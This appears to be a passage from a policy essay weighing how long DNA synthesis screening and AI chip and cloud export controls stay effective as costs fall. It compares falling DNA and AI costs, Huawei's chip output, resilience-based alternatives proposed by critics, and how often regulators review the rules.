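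Rules on hacking are harder to agree on. Washington and Beijing both want to stop criminals from robbing banks, but states also employ hackers, and thorough user checks might expose them. The two governments might agree to refuse help to obvious criminals, but they are much less likely to exchange the evidence needed to trace sophisticated users.

For cloud computing, agreement between countries depends more on the purpose of a check than on its method. The American identity checks that grew out of the 2021 order were meant to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented servers, a goal other countries could share. The November 2026 rule depends on whether a customer's parent company is Chinese. A cloud company might collect nearly the same ownership documents for both, but the Chinese government could support only the identity checks.

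China will not help to enforce chip licences, limits on renting chips or measures against distillation, because its own companies are the target. The United States can share these controls only with allies, and has to persuade or pressure countries that would rather sell to both sides. Mixing these controls with checks that China and the United States could share, such as a joint biology test, would put the shared checks at risk. If the United States used the test results to decide which Chinese models its agencies may buy, China would have a reason to withdraw.

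## How long such controls last, and what critics would do instead

Many of these controls depend on a number that stays fixed until officials change it, such as 50 nucleotides for a DNA order or 12 million TPP for rented chips. Meanwhile, the technology keeps getting cheaper and easier to use, so a sensible limit can become too loose within a few years, even if every seller obeys it. Supporters often defend such controls as a way to gain time, but critics would put more effort into helping society withstand misuse.

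### Cheaper DNA and shorter pieces

By IFP's figures, the price of poliovirus DNA has fallen from $300,000 in 2002 to under $1,000 now, or about 21 per cent a year. The real fall was smaller if the 2002 figure also includes laboratory work.

A lower price lets more people afford synthetic DNA. It also makes customer checks a larger share of the price, which gives sellers more reason to skip them. It doesn't make a dangerous sequence harder for software to recognise.

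HHS took 13 years to lower its screening threshold from 200 base pairs to 50 nucleotides. Meanwhile, short pieces of DNA have become more useful because scientists have got better at joining them. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt has criticised the November 2026 policy for requiring screening only for pieces of 50 nucleotides or more. IFP says one existing tool can screen pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms, so governments could lower the threshold again. But it is harder to tell from a shorter piece what the customer is making, and a lower threshold would apply to many more manufacturers.

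Benchtop synthesizers could eventually make the DNA seller unnecessary. Laboratories own few of them today, but IFP expects the machines to spread and to make longer sequences. It argues that building in safeguards now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later, and that cryptographic methods can allow screening even on a machine that is offline. Yet in November 2026 Joshua Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio knew of nobody working full-time on securing these machines.

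They also conceded that screening might one day become "less robust than we previously hoped". They pointed to better ways of joining short pieces of DNA and to AI agents, whose abilities may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches. They remain optimistic about the patches, but their warning about the future deserves attention because Sentinel Bio has little to gain from casting doubt on screening. The organisation has also started a programme on other chokepoints, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens.

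### Thirteen-fold a year

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of DNA. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, for example, a score of 75 per cent on a doctoral-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

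The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), estimates that the price of having AI do a given task has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. A task that cost $1 in January would cost 53 cents in April and about 8 cents the following January, a 13-fold fall in a year. At this rate, the price would fall 300-fold in about 27 months, while the price of viral DNA took 24 years to fall that far.

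Over two years, the cost would fall by a factor of 169 (13 × 13). Suppose the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell just as fast. BIS's November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre rent about 758 H100s to a Chinese customer without a licence. In two years, those 758 chips could do a job that takes about 128,000 today, which is more than the developer of a leading model needs. To keep blocking the same job, BIS would have to cut the cap to between four and five chips. A standard server has eight, so even very small customers would need a licence.

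### Cost per score and training compute

The effect on a training limit is probably much smaller than this. Roodman and Bye measure the cost of getting answers from a finished model, whereas a training limit counts chips or operations. Cheaper chips reduce a user's bill, but they do not reduce the number of operations in a training run. Developers also cut their prices when competitors catch up, which Roodman and Bye suggest may be why the fall in cost slows from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to about 5-fold two years later.

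A model that needs little computation to run may have taken more computation to train. Developers can train a small model for longer so that it performs like a larger one, or distil it from a large model that someone has already trained. Benchmarks in mathematics and chess are also weak evidence of how much a model could help someone cause harm.

Estimates of the fall in cost vary too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would be 25-fold to 100-fold over two years. It cites other estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. On the cautious assumption that the computation needed for *training* fell 3-fold a year, the 758 chips could do the work of about 6,800 after two years. BIS would still need to revise its cap, but it would have more time.

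The cost of running a model matters more once its weights are public. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on several measures. Chip and cloud controls can delay the first model with a dangerous ability, but they can do little to stop people from later running a similar one at home.

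### China's own chips

Export limits also weaken if the buyer can find a substitute. Epoch AI uses Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to measure the country's progress.

| | Huawei | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

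By this estimate, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Its best chip performs 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that an earlier Huawei chip performed 60 per cent as well as an H100.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply a processor with data. About a third of its 2026 chips will depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according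 to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Huawei's output as a share of NVIDIA's is the right figure for judging a race between the United States and China. It is less useful for judging whether China could build a model with a particular dangerous ability, which depends on total computing power. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and enough for more than 400 clusters of the size used to train DeepSeek-V3.

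Critics of export controls argue that they speed up this substitution, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from NVIDIA becomes a customer for Huawei. There is some evidence that Huawei is adapting. It appears to have designed one of its 2026 chips around slower memory that is easier to obtain, and it links 384 chips into one system to make up for each chip's weakness. Its output will nearly double this year. But the controls also deny Huawei's suppliers the best manufacturing equipment, which is why Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade.

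Nobody can observe how many chips Huawei would have made without the controls. Beijing has held up imports of H200s that Washington had approved, which suggests it wants a domestic industry whatever the United States allows. The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips while restricting their supply, and so far the restriction seems to matter more.

DNA screening could also encourage substitutes if delays led laboratories to buy their own synthesizers. Requiring built-in checks on synthesizers, as the November 2026 policy does for new machines, would reduce that incentive.

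### Control as a way to buy time

IFP argues for DNA screening as a way to keep dangerous material from attackers until better defenses are ready, so its case does not require screening to work forever. As AI improves, more people will be able to carry out difficult biological work. Vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment could eventually make a deliberate pandemic much less dangerous, but they will take years to develop and distribute.

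The best evidence on timing in IFP's essay is a trial that Active Site ran and Sentinel Bio co-funded. Active Site recruited 153 people with no biology experience for eight weeks of laboratory work and gave a random selection of them access to AI models from mid-2025. The models did not help substantially with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but participants who had them did better than the control group on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025, though AI models have improved a great deal since.

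Defences can also take a long time to reach people after scientists develop them. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

Delay has a different purpose in chip policy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy in which the United States restricts China's computing power while expanding its own and its partners'. This could give American developers a longer lead, but it would protect people from misuse of American models only if someone used the extra time to build defences.

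Suppose a new defence takes five years to build and attackers will have the means to cause a disaster in three. A control that delays them by two years closes the gap, but only if work on the defence starts now. If governments see the control as a reason to wait, they could end up just as exposed two years later.

### What the critics propose

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued against fixed compute limits in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She considered the thresholds governments had adopted shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. Developers can also improve a model with better data, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers, without using much more training compute.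 Hooker recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what regulators want it to do. If they want to examine the most advanced models, it should rise as developers train larger ones. If they want to stop people from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, it should fall as that ability takes less computing power to produce, and it will eventually cover many harmless projects. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, which supports Hooker's case for also using other measures, such as direct tests of what a model can do.

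In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They call attempts to limit who can have powerful AI "nonproliferation", and consider them hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall. Such attempts could also concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one company's model could affect much of society. They would rather build resilience, meaning the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. They want the main defences against misuse to be where an attack would take effect. For example, email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

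By that reasoning, DNA screening is partly a resilience measure. Although it restricts access to DNA, it protects against misuse of AI without restricting access to any model. Someone can therefore consistently support both open AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, as many protein designers do.

Biosecurity specialists also want more than screening, which Gigi Gronvall calls one tool among many. Edward You represented the FBI when HHS prepared its 2010 guidance. He writes in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group that prepared it did much less to understand customers' intentions than to identify dangerous sequences. He would now include people who understand logistics and how companies deal with their customers. He also wants AI's uses in biosecurity to get at least as much attention as its dangers.

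The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) blames the division of responsibility for biosecurity among dozens of government agencies, which tend to act only after something has gone wrong. It claims that a single dedicated agency could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. That claim is impossible to test, and a new agency would still depend on Congress for money and legal powers. But it would at least be clear who was responsible for any delay.

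Most of these proposals are compatible with screening. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a plan from Harvard's Belfer Center, includes screening in a chapter on prevention, followed by chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing attacks, responding to them and building resilience. IFP also wants better detection and countermeasures. The disagreement is mainly about where governments should put money and attention first.

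### Was the time used well?

The clearest example of a useful delay is when Microsoft's researchers kept their findings about AI-designed proteins confidential for ten months. The delay worked because they knew who had to act and what needed fixing.

Two decades after the first private screening efforts, IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. It expects the response to an attack in the near future to be much like the response to COVID-19, with lockdowns and a long wait for countermeasures. If so, governments have not used those two decades well. Partial, voluntary screening may not have given them much extra time either, since nobody knows whether it stopped a serious attack.

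Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are about four years behind NVIDIA's, while Yusuf Mahmood put China's leading models about seven months behind. Smuggling, rented chips, distillation and good engineering may explain part of the difference. The models might be even closer without the controls. Still, seven months is too short for most of the defences IFP has in mind.

Resilience has a similar problem. Governments could have prepared hospitals and stockpiled protective equipment at any time in the past 20 years without restricting anyone's access to DNA or AI. COVID-19 showed that many had not done enough. A government that neglects defences while a control gives it time to prepare may also neglect them without one. But money spent on hospitals would also help in a natural pandemic, so it is less likely to be wasted if no attack comes.

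The balance between the two approaches also depends on the threat. A software company can use AI to find a flaw and send every customer a fix within days, while a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered before it protects anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that institutions will adopt AI slowly, but attackers don't have to wait for them, and slow adoption could hold back defenders most. Restricting access is therefore easier to justify for dangerous biology than for hacking, and easiest where it affects few legitimate users.

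### How often officials review the rules

If a control is meant to gain time, officials need to update it before advances in the technology make it obsolete. The November 2026 DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI wants a law requiring one every two years. The table compares how far costs would fall between reviews if past trends continued. The DNA column uses the price of viral DNA since 2002. The AI columns use the lower estimate from *The Price of Progress* and the estimate from Roodman and Bye.

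| Time between reviews | Viral DNA | AI, at 5-fold a year | AI, at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.6-fold | 25-fold | 169-fold |
| Four years | 2.6-fold | 625-fold | 28,561-fold |

The four-year figures for AI overstate how far costs fall at any single level of performance, because the fall slows with time. Even so, a four-year review might suit DNA prices but would be far too slow for AI. AI costs that fall 13-fold a year fall 2.6-fold in four to five months.

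The DNA figures may be too reassuring, because a better way of joining short pieces could suddenly weaken the 50-nucleotide threshold, regardless of prices. The policy partly allows for this by making NIST responsible for the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm behind it, and NIST can presumably update both between reviews. EBRC had asked for regular updates to screening standards in its *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025).

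The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave no review date when it announced its November 2026 rule on rented chips. It can change the rule at any time, so it can act quickly, but it can also leave an outdated position in place for years. BIS said it was responding to rapid advances in cloud computing, yet it had largely kept to its 2009 view of rented computing power for almost 18 years.

The chip bills before Congress would set some deadlines. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to assess stronger tracking mechanisms within two years, but the assessment would not update the limit on rented computing power. BIS could commit to reviewing that limit every six months and publishing its reasons for keeping or changing it. But companies would have to plan for a rule that might change twice a year, which would make long data-centre contracts riskier.
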